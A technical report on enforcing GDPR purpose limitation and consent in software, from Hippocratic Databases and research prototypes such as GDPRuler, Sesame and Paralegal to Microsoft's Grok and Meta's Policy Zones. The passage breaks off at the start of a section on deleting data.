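The idea of storing permitted purposes next to the data predates the GDPR. *Hippocratic Databases* (Agrawal, Kiernan and colleagues, 2002), named after the oath that binds doctors to secrecy, sketched it for an online bookshop. The database stores in each record the purposes the customer agreed to when providing the data. Separate tables list, for every purpose and column, which employees and programs may read the data, which outside parties may receive it, and how long the shop keeps it. Every query must declare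 a purpose.

1. *Before the query runs*, the database checks that this user may read each requested column for the declared purpose. If someone in customer service asks for card numbers under "purchase", the query fails, because only the billing program may read them.
2. *While it runs*, the database hides every record that does not list the declared purpose.
3. *After it has run*, but before the user sees anything, the database compares the result with what such queries usually return.

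The third and last check is meant to catch an employee like Mallory, who wants to steal the email addresses of all customers. Customer service needs email addresses to answer questions about orders, so the first two checks let Mallory's query through. If the department normally looks up only customers with open orders and reads fewer than 1,000 records a day, the third check would flag the query on both counts.

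Researchers call this approach purpose-based access control. Under it, the invented shop would store the purposes "purchase" and "recommendation" with Ana's records in March, but not "training".

| Who asks | Declared purpose | What the program then does | Does it get Ana's rows? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping program | Purchase | Prints an address label | Yes |
| Data team | Recommendation | Computes her features | Yes |
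| Data team | Training | Trains the ranking model | No |
| Data team | Recommendation | Trains the ranking model | Yes |

In the last row, Ana's history ends up in the model even though the database works correctly. The database compares the declared purpose with the permitted ones but doesn't check whether the declaration is true. The list of authorised users helps if different people compute features and train models, but in many companies the same team does both. The check on unusual results may not help either, since both jobs read the whole click history.

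Agrawal and colleagues found a subtler problem in their design. Suppose Bob gives a shop his business number for general contact but agrees to telemarketing only on his home number. If the database stores purposes once per person, a telemarketing query will return both numbers. The shop can split the purpose into "telemarketing-home" and "telemarketing-business". Alternatively, it can store purposes separately for every person and column, but this makes each check slower.

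The paper reports no working system or tests, and it lists speed among the open questions. It suggests that with fewer than 32 purposes, a database could store each record's list of purposes as the bits of a single number and check a query with one operation.

### The cost of checking every read

A recent prototype does store purposes as bits. Stavrakakis, Misono and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Compliant Cloud Storage Systems*, built GDPRuler for key-value stores, databases that keep each value under a key and give up columns and complex queries in exchange for speed. GDPRuler sits between the applications and an unmodified store, either Redis or RocksDB. It adds to each record the owner, the allowed purposes, any objections, the processors that may see it and an expiry date. In simplified form, its rule for reading is:

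```
allow read  IF  the record has not expired
            AND (the asker owns it OR the owner shares it with the asker)
            AND every declared purpose is among the allowed purposes
            AND no declared purpose is among the objections
```

GDPRuler runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts so that even the cloud provider cannot read or change it. Programs also have to identify themselves with a registered key. The key establishes which program is requesting data, but the program still declares its own purpose, so a recommendation service that secretly trained a model would get Ana's rows here too. Stavrakakis and colleagues treat the security of application logic as outside their scope, and they leave it to lawyers to decide whether "improving user experience" is the same purpose as "product optimization".

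GDPRuler also doesn't detect when someone replaces the whole database with an older copy, although it does detect tampering with a record. Because the permissions are stored in the records, an older copy could bring back both Ana's clicks and the consent she has since withdrawn.

Stavrakakis and colleagues first measured ordinary reads and writes, with a million queries over 100,000 keys. With one client, GDPRuler handled about 62% as many queries per second as the bare store. Most of the loss came from the confidential virtual machine, which alone reduced throughput by 28–32%, while the GDPR checks and encryption reduced it by a further 8.6%. With 16 clients on RocksDB, GDPRuler's throughput fell to just under half that of the bare store. On Redis with many clients, GDPRuler was faster than the bare store, but the bare store used a slower type of connection, so this result is little evidence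 of how much the checks slow queries.

GDPR requests put a much heavier load on the store. The test workloads came from GDPRBench, an earlier benchmark by Shastri and colleagues that simulates controllers, customers and processors. Stavrakakis and colleagues report that this earlier work found delays of several seconds in Redis even on modest amounts of data. A key-value store can find a record quickly when given its key, but a request for all data about one person doesn't supply the keys, so without extra support the store has to read every record. Logging adds to the load because a compliant system writes a detailed entry for each operation on personal data.

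GDPRuler had the same problem without an index, a list of which records belong to which person or purpose. With 100,000 records, it completed 12 operations a second on the customer workload and about 5 on the controller workload. Indexes on owner and purpose made the customer workload run 182 times faster and the processor workload 13 times faster. Full logging slowed the system by less than 2%, but a million operations on a 103 MB store produced 463 MB of logs, or 88 MB after compression.

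So the checks add fairly little overhead, and most of the delay in answering people's requests comes from missing indexes. The tests are weaker evidence of how reliably GDPRuler refuses forbidden queries, because Stavrakakis and colleagues made sure that the queries in these runs carried valid policies, so they mostly timed permitted reads.

An index by owner also assumes that each record has only one owner. Ana's gift order concerns both her and the friend who receives it. GDPRuler answers an access request with the records that the requester owns, so if the shop stored the order as Ana's, the response to the friend's request would omit it. Dak Albab's *Practical Privacy via New Systems and Abstractions* describes K9db, a database with built-in support for access requests, so developers need not write a separate search through every table. Someone still has to specify whose data each row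 contains, and for the gift order that means deciding a legal question as well as how to design the table.

### Wrapping the data inside the program

To catch the data team in the last row of the table, a system has to track the data after the query returns it. Researchers have worked on this technique, called information flow control, for decades, but it is little used, mostly for practical reasons. Some systems require a special programming language. Others track every value while the program runs, which increased the running time by 33% and 75% in two published examples.

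Some systems simplify the problem by supporting only one kind of program. PrivGuard handles analyses of tabular data, and RuleKeeper handles web applications built with a particular set of frameworks. *Paralegal* (Adam, Zech and colleagues, 2025) explains that such tools come with descriptions of what the usual library functions in their field do, so they need not analyse the libraries' code. However, they cannot handle a library from outside the field. A tool like PrivGuard might suit the scripts that the shop's analysts run on warehouse tables, but not the app that collects the clicks.

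Sesame, from Brown University, covers web applications more generally, as long as they are written in Rust, a language whose compiler strictly tracks which code may read or change a value. The *Sesame* paper (Dak Albab, Agvanian and colleagues, 2024) explains the system using a site where students hand in homework.

1. Sesame's versions of the web and database libraries deliver each item in a *policy container*, a wrapper that holds the value together with its policy. The application can store the container and pass it around, but the compiler rejects code that tries to open it.
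2. To compute with the value, for instance to put a student's answer into an email, the developer writes a *privacy region*, a short piece of code that receives the bare value. Sesame puts the result into a new container with the policies of all the inputs.
3. A static analysis, which examines code without running it, checks that the region cannot leak the value, for example by writing it to a file. If the analysis cannot confirm this, the developer can run the region in a sandbox, which cuts it off from the rest of the program's memory and from the operating system.
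4. When data is about to leave the application, Sesame runs the policy. An answer may go to its author, the instructor or that lecture's discussion leaders.
5. Some exits are not covered by Sesame's libraries, such as a third-party email package. For these the developer writes a *critical region* and declares the recipient. Sesame checks the declared recipient against the policy, and a colleague reads the code, confirms that it really writes to that address, and signs it. Any later change to the code or its libraries voids the signature.

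The declared recipient in step 5 resembles the declared purpose of 2002, except that now a person compares the declaration with the code.

The containers also stop most implicit flows, in which a program reveals a value without copying it. If the shop's code showed a banner only to customers who had bought pregnancy tests, the banner would disclose the purchase. In Sesame, code outside a privacy region cannot make such a choice based on a wrapped value. For convenience, however, the application can check the length of a wrapped list, or whether a value is missing, unless the policy forbids it.

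Dak Albab and colleagues tested Sesame on four applications, the largest of which, Portfolio, handles admissions to Czech high schools. Moving Portfolio to Sesame took 30 hours of work, mostly to change types where the compiler reported errors. The team also ran Sesame's static analysis on 98 privacy regions they had checked by hand. It rejected all 18 that leaked and accepted 66 of the 80 that did not. Six of the 14 false alarms came from code that used an encryption library in a style the analysis did not support. The sandbox could not run that library either, so a person had to review all six.

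Ordinary pages became 3–10% slower, and operations that used the sandbox became 10–55% slower. The automatic guarantees covered about 95% of the application code, leaving at most 5% across the four applications for a reviewer to judge. The reviewer also has to judge the outside libraries that a critical region calls, which the 5% doesn't include.

Users of Sesame have to trust the compiler, the static analysis, the sandbox, Sesame's libraries, the reviewers and, above all, the policies. If a developer reads data from an unsupported source and forgets to wrap it, Sesame cannot check it. Dak Albab and colleagues assume that developers are honest but make mistakes. Sesame cannot stop code that deliberately searches the program's memory for Ana's clicks.

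### Finding privacy bugs before the code runs

Paralegal, also from Brown and for Rust, looks for errors in the source code and does not intervene while the program runs. This makes it easier to adopt, but its guarantees are weaker.

With Paralegal, a privacy engineer writes a rule in stylised English, using markers such as "user data", and the developers attach these markers to the matching parts of their code. Paralegal then builds a graph in which each node is a value at some point in the program, and an arrow means that one value can affect another. Each rule either forbids or requires a path through this graph.

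Adam and colleagues' main example is Plume, a blogging application. When users deleted their accounts, Plume deleted their posts but left their comments online. The rule requires that every type of user data reach a deletion query and that the program execute the query. The graph contained no path from comments to such a query, so Paralegal reported the bug.

In their account, an earlier version of this rule used a single marker, "deletes", which had no correct place in Plume's code because one function prepared deletion queries without running them and another ran queries of every kind. The engineer and the developer had to rewrite the rule together.

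Paralegal's "must reach" condition can require a flow, whereas classic information flow control can only forbid one. Adam and colleagues wrote 11 rules for eight applications and found that the classic approach could express only six, with deletion rules among those it could not. The same difference appeared in the formal work on enforcement, where a program could suppress a forbidden use but had to cause a missing erasure. Paralegal does neither and only reports the missing erasure to the developer.

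It found seven bugs in three of the eight applications. Two were new, both in Lemmy, a social media platform. One let users write to communities that moderators had removed, through sixteen of the places where Lemmy accepts requests, in addition to five that the developers already knew of. The other let a banned moderator lift their own ban. Lemmy's developers confirmed both bugs.

Six of the applications took less than about two seconds to check, and Lemmy, the slowest, took 22.5 seconds. These times are for a quick mode that does not examine the code in external libraries. If a developer moved a marked function into a library, the quick mode would miss the marker, and a rule could pass when it should fail.

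When Paralegal cannot analyze a library's code, it assumes that any input may affect any output, unless Rust's types rule this out. An assumed connection that does not exist causes a false alarm under a rule that forbids the flow, but it can hide a missing deletion under a rule that requires data to reach a deletion query.

Paralegal can also miss real connections in code that switches off Rust's safety checks, and wherever data leaves the program and comes back. If one function writes Ana's clicks to a file and another reads the file, the graph has no arrow between them. This is a serious limit for a data pipeline like the shop's, whose six stages pass data to one another through queues, tables and files. The shop could check each program separately, but it would need another system to carry the labels between programs.

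Paralegal cannot fully check rules that depend on facts known only while the program runs. Freedit, another of the eight applications, is supposed to delete viewing histories after three days. Paralegal can confirm that the deletion depends on some check of the expiry date, but not that the limit is three days. Adam and colleagues advise developers to investigate any problems it reports and not to treat a clean result as proof of compliance.

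Labels and rules also have to keep working when the code changes. To test this, Adam and colleagues ran one Paralegal rule on every version of the database Atomic from June 2021 to March 2024, 936 of which compiled. Paralegal reported a known permission bug in each version until the developers fixed it, and none afterwards. The rule never needed changing, and someone had to move a marker in only one version. This is encouraging, although the rule depended on only about 900 lines on average, and only 66 versions changed any of them. Rules that cover a whole application would probably need more upkeep.

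### Carrying consent into training

Of these systems, Sesame has the clearest test of consent in machine learning. Dak Albab and colleagues added a model that predicts grades to the homework site, and a policy that allows a student's grades to be used for training only if the student consents. Training ran in a sandbox and took 55% longer than without Sesame, mostly because the program had to copy the grades into the sandbox first. The model was a simple linear regression and the database held only 100 students, so this result is weak evidence of how much Sesame would slow the training of a large model.

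It is harder to handle a student who withdraws consent after training. Under Sesame's rules, the result of a region inherits the policies of all its inputs. If the consent policy looked up each student's current choice, one withdrawal could block predictions for everyone. If it stored the choice in force when training began, the withdrawal would have no effect until the next training run. A reviewer could also sign a critical region that returns the model without any policy, which is reclassification. Ana's shop would face the same choice with its ranking model. Removing her influence from the finished model is a separate problem, called machine unlearning.

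The homework site also automatically reclassifies one kind of data. It may release average grades only if they combine results from at least a set number of students. The shop could use a similar rule to determine when its counts of product pairs no longer need Ana's label, but someone would first have to choose the number and be able to justify it.

In medicine, the data often belongs to several hospitals that are not allowed to pool it. Federated data processing sends the analysis to the hospitals instead, and each returns only its results. *Compliance Management for Federated Data Processing* (Kokash, Belloum and Grosso, 2026) describes BraneHub, a system for setting up such projects. A researcher registers the study's purpose and the data it needs. Each hospital fills in a form about its data, its location and its own rules, and a language model helps turn the answers into rules that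 software can apply.

A request then has to meet five conditions:

- the requester's role has access to this data
- the project is in the right phase
- the two jurisdictions permit the exchange
- the purpose is one allowed for this role and this data
- the data is on the minimal list for that purpose

In one example, a data manager may use scans of children to prepare and anonymise a dataset. If the same person asks for the same scans to model how a drug works, the request fails.

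The requester supplies the purpose here as well, but a hospital is better able to check it than an ordinary database is. The analysis arrives as a program that runs on the hospital's own machines, and the hospital can inspect the program before approving it.

Consent is less developed. The hospital's form has a single yes-or-no field for whether patients have consented to this use of their data, so it cannot record that some agreed and others refused. Kokash and colleagues sketch a workflow with a step that would let through only the records of patients who consented, but they present the format as future work. Their sample policy for the hospital scenario checks the role, the data and the action, but not purpose or consent. They have tested individual components but not a complete project with real hospitals, so BraneHub's design is plausible but has not yet been shown to work as a control.

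### From a few applications to a company

Few systems of this kind have reached real users. *SoK* (Birrell, Rodolitz and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 270 computer science papers on internet privacy laws. Of the 45 that dealt with tools and systems, 23 presented working prototypes and only six presented tools with a substantial number of real users. Companies have also built their own systems, such as Policy Zones, which Meta uses to control data flows in its batch processing (Meta, 2025).

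Existing code is one obstacle to adopting Sesame. Portfolio had about 5,100 lines before the move to Sesame, and it was already in Rust. As a rough estimate, converting ten million lines by hand at the same rate would take nearly 59,000 hours, or about thirty years of one person's work. Other programmers might be slower than the people who moved Portfolio, who had designed Sesame, but a company could divide the work and start with its most sensitive data. It would first have to rewrite any code that wasn't in Rust.

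Language models can read code in many languages without developers having to mark it up or rewrite it. Aloraini's *Surfacing Hidden Privacy Risks in Code* reports a test on nine production codebases in four languages, with more than 183,000 methods. Giving the model examples to consult more than doubled the number of confirmed privacy issues it found but did not significantly reduce the rate of false alarms. Unlike Sesame's analysis, this kind of search offers no guarantee about code it does not flag.

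Writing correct rules is another obstacle, even for small programs. Adam and colleagues tried writing rules from each application's functions and documentation, as a privacy engineer would, without looking at the code. The rules fit without revision in only two of the eight applications. For mCaptcha, a service that tells people from bots, they wrote a rule based on their understanding that it collected performance statistics only from website owners who had opted in. Paralegal reported that the code broke this rule. The developers replied that they always collected the statistics and that the opt-in covered only sharing them, but said they were open to reconsidering this. During the discussion, they also found a different bug. When an owner withdrew consent, mCaptcha deleted all the statistics instead of just the consent.

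## Companies' accounts of systems in production

In a large company, the people who write the privacy rules rarely read the code that has to follow them. *Bootstrapping Privacy Compliance in Big Data Systems* (Sen, Guha and colleagues, 2014) describes how Microsoft used to apply its privacy policy to its search engine, Bing. Lawyers wrote the policy, employees known as privacy champions worked out what it meant for each product, and developers changed the code. Auditors later asked whether the changes were still in place. A single step could take weeks because people had to find out whom to talk to and then hold several meetings.

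Microsoft automated part of this process with two tools, Grok and Legalease. Grok maps Bing's data every day and checks it against the rules, which lawyers and privacy champions write in the Legalease language. According to Carnegie Mellon University, where some of the researchers worked, Bing adopted Grok first and found writing policies for it cumbersome until Legalease arrived.

### Rules that lawyers can write

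A Legalease rule allows or denies something, with exceptions that can have their own exceptions. One of Sen and colleagues' examples is a promise not to use full IP addresses for advertising. An IP address identifies a device's internet connection and shows roughly where the device is.

```
DENY  DataType IPAddress   UseForPurpose Advertising
EXCEPT
  ALLOW  DataType IPAddress:Truncated
```

The word after the colon gives the state of the data. A truncated address has lost its last part but still shows the approximate location. Other possible states are encrypted, expired and opted out. An advertising job that reads full addresses breaks the rule because the DENY line applies, but one that truncates them first falls under the exception. The rule doesn't cover jobs that detect abuse. Rules can also restrict where Bing stores data and which team uses it.

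An exception affects only the rule directly around it, so someone who edits one clause doesn't have to reread the whole policy. Sen and colleagues also proved that a policy gives exactly one answer, allowed or denied, for every point in the data map. The tradeoff is that Legalease can express very little about time. It has no equivalent of the "since" operator that handled Ana's withdrawal.

Twelve Microsoft employees, most of them privacy champions with little coding experience, tested the language. They spent an average of 2.4 minutes reading a page of instructions and 14 minutes translating nine clauses of a privacy policy. Their answers averaged 4.65 on a correctness scale from 1 to 5. That is a good result for so little training, but the group was small, and participants chose data types and purposes from ready-made lists instead of having to define their own.

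### Finding the data in Bing

A rule about IP addresses can't be enforced until someone knows which columns contain them. Bing had tens of millions of files, and Microsoft did not want to ask all of Bing's several thousand developers to label their data, so its Grok system inferred most of the labels automatically.

1. It read the logs to see which jobs had read and written which files, and who had run them. It guessed a job's purpose from the team, so a job run by the abuse team counted as abuse detection.
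2. It looked for telling column names. A column with "email" in its name probably holds email addresses, but `emailResponseRate` holds a number, and `entityEmail` turned out to hold the addresses of businesses from public web pages. One person spent a week on a file of about 3,200 lines of such patterns, some 2,500 of which were exceptions.
3. It analysed the code to connect each output column to the input columns that could affect it, including those the job used only to filter rows. Labels then spread along these connections.
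4. It picked out the columns whose labels would spread furthest, and asked their developers to confirm them. Twelve teams checked 18 items each on average, which was enough to give 60% of the map labels with high confidence.

This cautious analysis works because the languages Bing used for data jobs are restrictive. A job has no hidden shared memory, and a custom function can read only the columns passed to it. In an ordinary programming language, the same analysis would soon link almost every piece of data to every other.

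On an average day, Grok processed 77,000 jobs and 1.1 million unique lines of code, a fifth of which had changed since the day before. It built the map in 20 minutes and took another 10 minutes to label and check four weeks of data use. By 2014 it had been running for more than a year.

Grok works from logs, so it detects violations only after a job has run and can't block them. It produces a ranked list for people to investigate. Sen and colleagues report that auditors' time had become the bottleneck.

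Grok would also be poorly suited to enforcing Ana's choices. If the shop's data team both computed recommendations and trained models, Grok would infer the same purpose for both jobs. Its labels apply to a whole column of a file, so they would not distinguish Ana's clicks from those of a customer who had agreed to training unless the shop stored the two customers' clicks separately.

### An internal warning at Facebook

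Facebook had a similar problem, according to a leaked 2021 document written by privacy engineers on the team that builds its advertising system. Franceschi-Bicchierai (2022) reported on the document in *Facebook Doesn't Know What It Does With Your Data*, for Vice's technology site, Motherboard. The engineers wrote that Facebook lacked "an adequate level of control and explainability over how our systems use data", and so could not confidently promise regulators that "we will not use X data for Y purpose".

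They compared user data to a bottle of ink poured into a lake. Once data with different sources and restrictions had mixed in Facebook's open systems, nobody could easily separate it again. Vice gives an earlier example of what this can lead to. Facebook took phone numbers that people had supplied to secure their accounts and used them to suggest friends and target advertising, until journalists and academics exposed the practice.

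Information Age's *Facebook has lost control of your data* reports that Facebook had assumed it could attach policies to data that would follow it from system to system. The engineers doubted that this would satisfy regulators. They proposed a single choke point that all data would have to pass through before entering the advertising systems.

Meta, Facebook's parent company, replied that the document left out its "extensive processes and controls" and did not demonstrate non-compliance. It said the document described technical solutions it was building to extend existing measures. Two employees whom Meta made available to Vice said that the company did not yet have technical control over every piece of data, but that some controls already worked, such as a flag that travels with data whose owner has opted out of its use for advertising.

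The engineers were arguing for a large investment, so they had a reason to describe the problem starkly. But they knew the systems, did not expect to be quoted, and were writing things that could hurt their employer if made public. Meta's reply doesn't contradict their main point, because a company can have many controls and still be unable to trace where its data goes. The document is strong evidence about the state of the advertising systems in 2021, but weaker evidence that any particular use of data broke the law.

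In a US lawsuit over users' privacy, a November 2021 order required Facebook to list and describe the data sources that might hold information about the people suing it, according to the *Amended Order Regarding Production of Named Plaintiff Data* (2022). A company with complete data lineage could produce that list by running a query.

### Why permissions were not enough

Meta's main technical control is Policy Zones, which applies information flow control to the company's systems. Before that, Meta relied on what it calls point checks, which were either `if` statements in programs or access control lists recording who may open each dataset. In the post that introduced Policy Zones, Meta explains why these checks proved inadequate. An access control list applies to a whole dataset, so data for different purposes has to be kept in separate datasets, even where the same code processes both.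 Neither kind of check controls how data is used after a program reads it. If a permitted job copies Ana's clicks into a new table, someone has to notice the copy and write a new list for it.

Meta then added data lineage to find the copies and adjust their permissions. This helped on a small scale, but people still had to audit many individual datasets and found problems only after the data had moved.

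Meta's Policy Zones starts with a label on the data source. In the main example, the label `MESSAGING_DATA` marks information about messages, such as when Messenger delivered them, but not their content. A central configuration lists the purposes for which the company may use data with this label. Meta also controls who can create a label, attach it to a dataset or remove it.

The main rule is that derived data must be at least as restricted as the data it came from. If a program writes messaging data to a log, the log must have the same label as the data, and so must the message queue that carries the log and the warehouse table that receives it.

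### One query, step by step

Suppose an engineer wants to know how many messages each user sends per day. In simplified form, the query reads one table and writes another:

```
INSERT INTO messages_sent
SELECT   sender, COUNT(*)
FROM     message_metadata
WHERE    day = '2026-05-04'
GROUP BY sender
```

The input table, `message_metadata`, has the label `MESSAGING_DATA`. The output table is new and has none.

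1. *Parsing.* Before the database engine touches any data, a parser turns the query into a tree that shows its inputs, its outputs and what it does to the data.
2. *Flow check.* The Policy Evaluation Service looks up the labels at both ends. The daily count derives from messaging data, so the output table needs the same label. The service refuses the flow, and a debugging tool shows the engineer how to repair it. When the intention is clear from the context, the system may add the label itself.
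3. *Purpose check.* The engineer labels `messages_sent` and tries again. The service now compares the purpose of the job with the purposes the label allows. If a query reads several tables, it has to satisfy the labels of all of them.
4. *Signed token.* The service approves the flow and issues a token with a cryptographic signature. The database engine presents the token when it opens the tables. The service that manages table permissions used to see only that a certain account wanted to read a certain table. From the token it can now tell that the read belongs to an approved flow.
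5. *Execution.* The engine reads the input and writes the counts.

If the label permits spam detection but not advertising, the possible outcomes are these:

| Label on `messages_sent` | Purpose of the job | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | Spam detection | Blocked, because the label would be lost |
| `MESSAGING_DATA` | Spam detection | Allowed |
| `MESSAGING_DATA` | Advertising | Blocked, because the label excludes this purpose |
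| None, after an approved reclassification | Spam detection | Allowed |

Like the purpose-based databases described earlier, the purpose check depends on people stating their purpose truthfully. Lying gains them less here, because the output keeps the label. Someone who falsely claims to be fighting spam can get a table of message counts, but a later job that tries to use the table for advertising is subject to the same restriction.

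A label on a whole table cannot record that Ana refused to let her data be used for training while her neighbour agreed. Consent has to be looked up for each person, and the flow check can require proof that the job has done this. Meta reports trillions of consent checks an hour in its warehouse, and tens of millions of data flows a day.

### Switching it on

Adding a label to an existing table could stop hundreds of jobs at once, so Meta first runs Policy Zones in logging mode, which records violations but lets the data through.

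Meta explains the process with an invented rule that allows banana data in smoothies but not in banana bread. A web request reads from the banana database and writes to two logs. Policy Zones reports both writes. The engineers label the first log, which serves a permitted purpose, and stop the program from writing banana data to the second. Once no violations remain, they switch to enforcement mode. If a developer later adds a write to an unlabelled log, the system blocks it.

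Engineers can resolve a violation in a third way, by reclassifying the flow as permitted if it doesn't really use or pass on the restricted data.

For warehouse data, a tool at Meta simulates which data flows a new label would break and suspends them, and engineers then work through them one by one. Since the aim is to keep production running, suspending a flow presumably means temporarily exempting it from the label, so the rule does not fully apply until engineers have dealt with every flow. Meta doesn't report how long this usually takes, but it says that one complex requirement can involve hundreds or thousands of engineers.

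### Mapping where data goes

Engineers also have to find data flows before they can fix them. Meta first spent several years building a catalogue that describes the contents of millions of tables, programs and models. It identifies those contents partly with machine learning, then connects the entries using lineage, a record of how data moves between them.

Meta gives the example of the religion that people enter in Facebook Dating, which it may use to suggest partners but not to personalise its other products. To trace data inside web programs, Meta analyses the code for paths that the data could take, some of which never occur in practice. A second tool, Privacy Probes, samples real requests and compares the values that come in with those that go out. If "Atheist" comes in and "Atheist" goes into a log, the tool reports a flow with high confidence. It finds no match if two religions come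 in and the program logs only the number 2.

The number comes from the religion data, so this is a real flow. The tool reports it with low confidence, together with unrelated pairs, and people have to sort them. The share of Ana's visits that went to running shoes is the same kind of value. If the app computed it, no incoming value would match it.

In the warehouse, Meta reads the connections from logged SQL queries and doesn't need to match values. For AI systems, it uses the configuration of each training job, which names the tables, the features and the resulting model. Jha and Aydin (2026) report in *Architecting Scalable Data Lineage Graph for Privacy Compliance and Agentic Analysis* that the combined graph has billions of connections.

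To find everything that contains religion data, a developer starts at the source and follows the graph until the evidence becomes weak. The developer or an automated rule then decides which uncertain branches to drop. Dropping a branch also removes everything downstream of it, which saves much work but can hide many related tables if the decision was wrong. Meta relies on Policy Zones as the safeguard. If the source has a label, this runtime check should still stop a flow that the developer overlooked, at least in systems that have it.

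### Training jobs and models

Meta applies the same method to machine learning. A training workflow takes on the labels of the data it reads and passes them to everything it writes, including temporary tables and the finished model. If another team builds a new model from that one, the restriction applies to the new model too.

Each workflow also has a "model type", which states what the model is for. The type `messaging_spam_filter` has the label `MESSAGING_DATA`, so models of this type can learn from message metadata. Engineers can override the labels that the system infers, so the check's reliability depends heavily on who reviews the overrides. As with SQL, the system checks the job's description, not individual rows.

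The laboratory systems left open what restrictions a trained model should carry. Meta's design partly resolves this by labelling the model with the purposes of its training data, but the label does not record whose data that was. If Ana withdrew her consent after training, the shop could use such a system to find every model trained on the click table, but not to find out what those models had learned from her data.

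In October 2025 Meta described how it uses these tools for its AI glasses. When a wearer looks at a building and asks what it is, the glasses send sensor data and the question through the Meta AI app to a language model. Lineage tracks the interaction through the web servers and into the warehouse. It records the model version and the model's response, and connects the warehouse tables to any training job that reads them. Engineers use this map to decide where to place Policy Zones. A training job that reads the protected data can start only if every dataset it uses is permitted for the job's purpose. Programs called verifiers check for new or changed flows.

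Meta presents this as a way to prove that it follows its policies. The design can prove that the flows in the graph passed a check, but not that the graph contains all the flows. Meta writes that it has built its privacy library into all relevant data systems, but earlier that year it described warehouse code that its tools could not follow.

### What proved difficult

If everything derived from messaging data inherits its label, a single unnecessary read of that data can restrict a long chain of harmless tables. Meta calls this label creep and handles it through reclassification, the approved removal of a label. Depending on the label, removal can be approved because another privacy system protects the data, a transformation hides individuals, or a human expert has reviewed the case. One such transformation is differential privacy, which adds random noise to statistics so that they reveal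 very little about any one person.

The policy language in the first version of Meta's Policy Zones could state intricate conditions directly, so it had little need for reclassification. But when Policy Zones blocked a job, engineers could not work out why. Meta replaced the language with labels that, unlike the data types in Legalease, have no hierarchy, and moved the intricate conditions into the reclassification system.

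That was probably the right choice for the engineers, since people tend to work around controls they do not understand. The flow check is now simple and most of the judgement lies in decisions to remove a label, so an outsider would now need to examine those decisions. Meta controls them through safeguards separate from Policy Zones. It does not report how many reclassifications it approves or how often a later review reverses one.

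In the talk *Purpose Limitation with Policy Zones*, Meta engineer Marsala (2025) lists three early designs that Meta later dropped. They made the system faster to build but left gaps. The first passed policies automatically from service to service. The second used a single policy for every requirement, and may be what Meta elsewhere calls a monolithic annotation interface, which produced conflicts when data from several requirements came together. The third checked every data store at one central point. The engineers of 2021 had also wanted a choke point, but only for data entering the advertising systems. Meta has instead built its controls around labels that travel with the data, the general approach those engineers doubted.

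Meta's parser cannot read warehouse jobs that run ordinary programs instead of SQL, so Meta tries to record what each program reads and connect it to what the program later writes. Where this fails, Meta goes back to keeping the data in separate silos, the method that Policy Zones was meant to replace. Systems without Policy Zones still use point checks. Policy Zones also has two versions, one for the warehouse and one for web and backend services. When data crosses between them, a separate process ensures that the restrictions on one side "eventually" appear on the other. Any unprotected interval before they appear would be easy to miss.

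Meta reports that connecting Policy Zones to its systems took years. The first checks used too much computing power for the busiest services, and several rounds of simplification made them ten times as efficient. Early users had to do much of the labelling by hand and often got it wrong, which meant more work later. Few other companies could put as much money and staff into privacy as Meta. It reports in its *Privacy Progress Update* that it has spent more than $8 billion on its whole privacy programme since 2019 and that over 3,000 employees work mainly on privacy.

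Kirti and Marsala (2024), in *Approaches and Challenges to Purpose Limitation across Diverse Data Uses*, write that the industry has no well-defined way to translate purpose restrictions into code, data and systems. They also mention data flows that are lawful only under certain conditions, and restrictions that apply to single rows or columns.

### Canva and LinkedIn

Other companies have described narrower systems at PEPR, an annual conference on privacy engineering. Canva, which makes online design software, trains models on its users' content for tools such as its background remover. USENIX's *PEPR '25 Conference Program* (2025) describes the company's platform for consent to this training, which extends from the screen where users choose to the controls on more than 100 models. The platform is close to what Ana's shop needs because it treats training as a separate use that requires its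 own consent.

In 2026, Canva presented a system for deleting data on schedule. According to USENIX's *PEPR '26 Conference Program* (2026), it covers thousands of storage instances and needs only a few lines of code for each service. Canva keeps the retention policy separate from the deletion code, so it can change a retention period without changing any code. Each service provides the details of its own data. The system also supports daily audits, which are more informative than a record that someone set an expiry date.

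LinkedIn's pipeline removes identifying information from records of billions of advertising events a day before the company uses them for performance reports and billing. The company no longer has to control every later use if the records cannot be connected to a person. Otherwise, the GDPR still applies, and a team that wrongly believes the data is anonymous may handle it less carefully.

### How many violations get through

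All of these accounts come from people who built the systems or work for the companies that run them. They are good evidence that information flow control can operate on millions of datasets, which the laboratory prototypes could not show. Their descriptions of failed designs are also fairly credible, because companies have little reason to invent them.

The accounts do not report what share of forbidden flows the systems fail to catch. Sen and colleagues explain that they could not provide this figure for Bing because counting the violations that Grok missed would have required the correct label of every column, which nobody knew. They checked a random sample of the labels that Grok had assigned from column names and found that most were right, but this check could not find IP addresses in columns that had never been labelled as containing them. They also warn that Grok offers only weak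 guarantees against developers who deliberately mislabel their data.

Meta says that it measures the coverage of its data lineage, but it publishes no percentage. The numbers it does publish, such as trillions of consent checks an hour, measure how much work the system does, and they could be much the same if the system missed one data flow in ten.

Other figures and projects give a rough idea of how much work remains. At PEPR in 2026, Katriel Cohn-Gordon of Meta said that the company had about 500 privacy requirements and that roughly half relied on automated verifiers, according to USENIX. People review the other half. At the 2025 conference, Sam Havron, also of Meta, gave a talk titled *Remediating Systemic Privacy Incidents*, about a programme that groups similar privacy incidents to find their common causes. The existence of such a programme suggests that some kinds of incident recur.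 In 2026, Meta's engineers still listed gaps in lineage among the ways that a newer tool for implementing privacy requirements could fail.

None of Meta's engineering posts cites an outside audit of Policy Zones. The company's 2019 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission requires an independent third party to assess its privacy programme every two years, but the posts do not draw on those assessments.

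A company could estimate how many data flows it has missed, without knowing every correct label, by planting fake customer records in a restricted table and searching for them in places they should never reach, such as advertising data. Meta's Privacy Probes already compare values in a similar way within a single web request. Searching for planted records would catch plain copies but miss data that a program had turned into counts or scores. An outside auditor could repeat the test without understanding the whole system.

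## Deleting data from storage and from trained models

A company that cannot trace all its data flows cannot delete reliably, because it will miss the copies it has lost track of. How much it has to delete depends on what the person has asked for. When Ana withdraws her consent, a check before each read is enough to stop the invented shop from using her clicks. If she asks for erasure, the shop also has to find her clicks in every table and delete all those it may not lawfully keep.

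Neither duty requires the shop to undo everything it did with the data. Suppose Ben, Ana's neighbour, agreed to training in March and withdrew in May. The April training run remains lawful. But if the resulting model contains personal data about Ben, using the model in June needs its own legal basis, just as using his old clicks would. Without one, Ben can demand erasure. If the model contains no personal data about him, the shop can go on using it. Ana never agreed to training, so if a job used her history anyway, the training was unlawful from the start, and that alone gives her a right to erasure under Article 17.

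### Copies, backups and shared records

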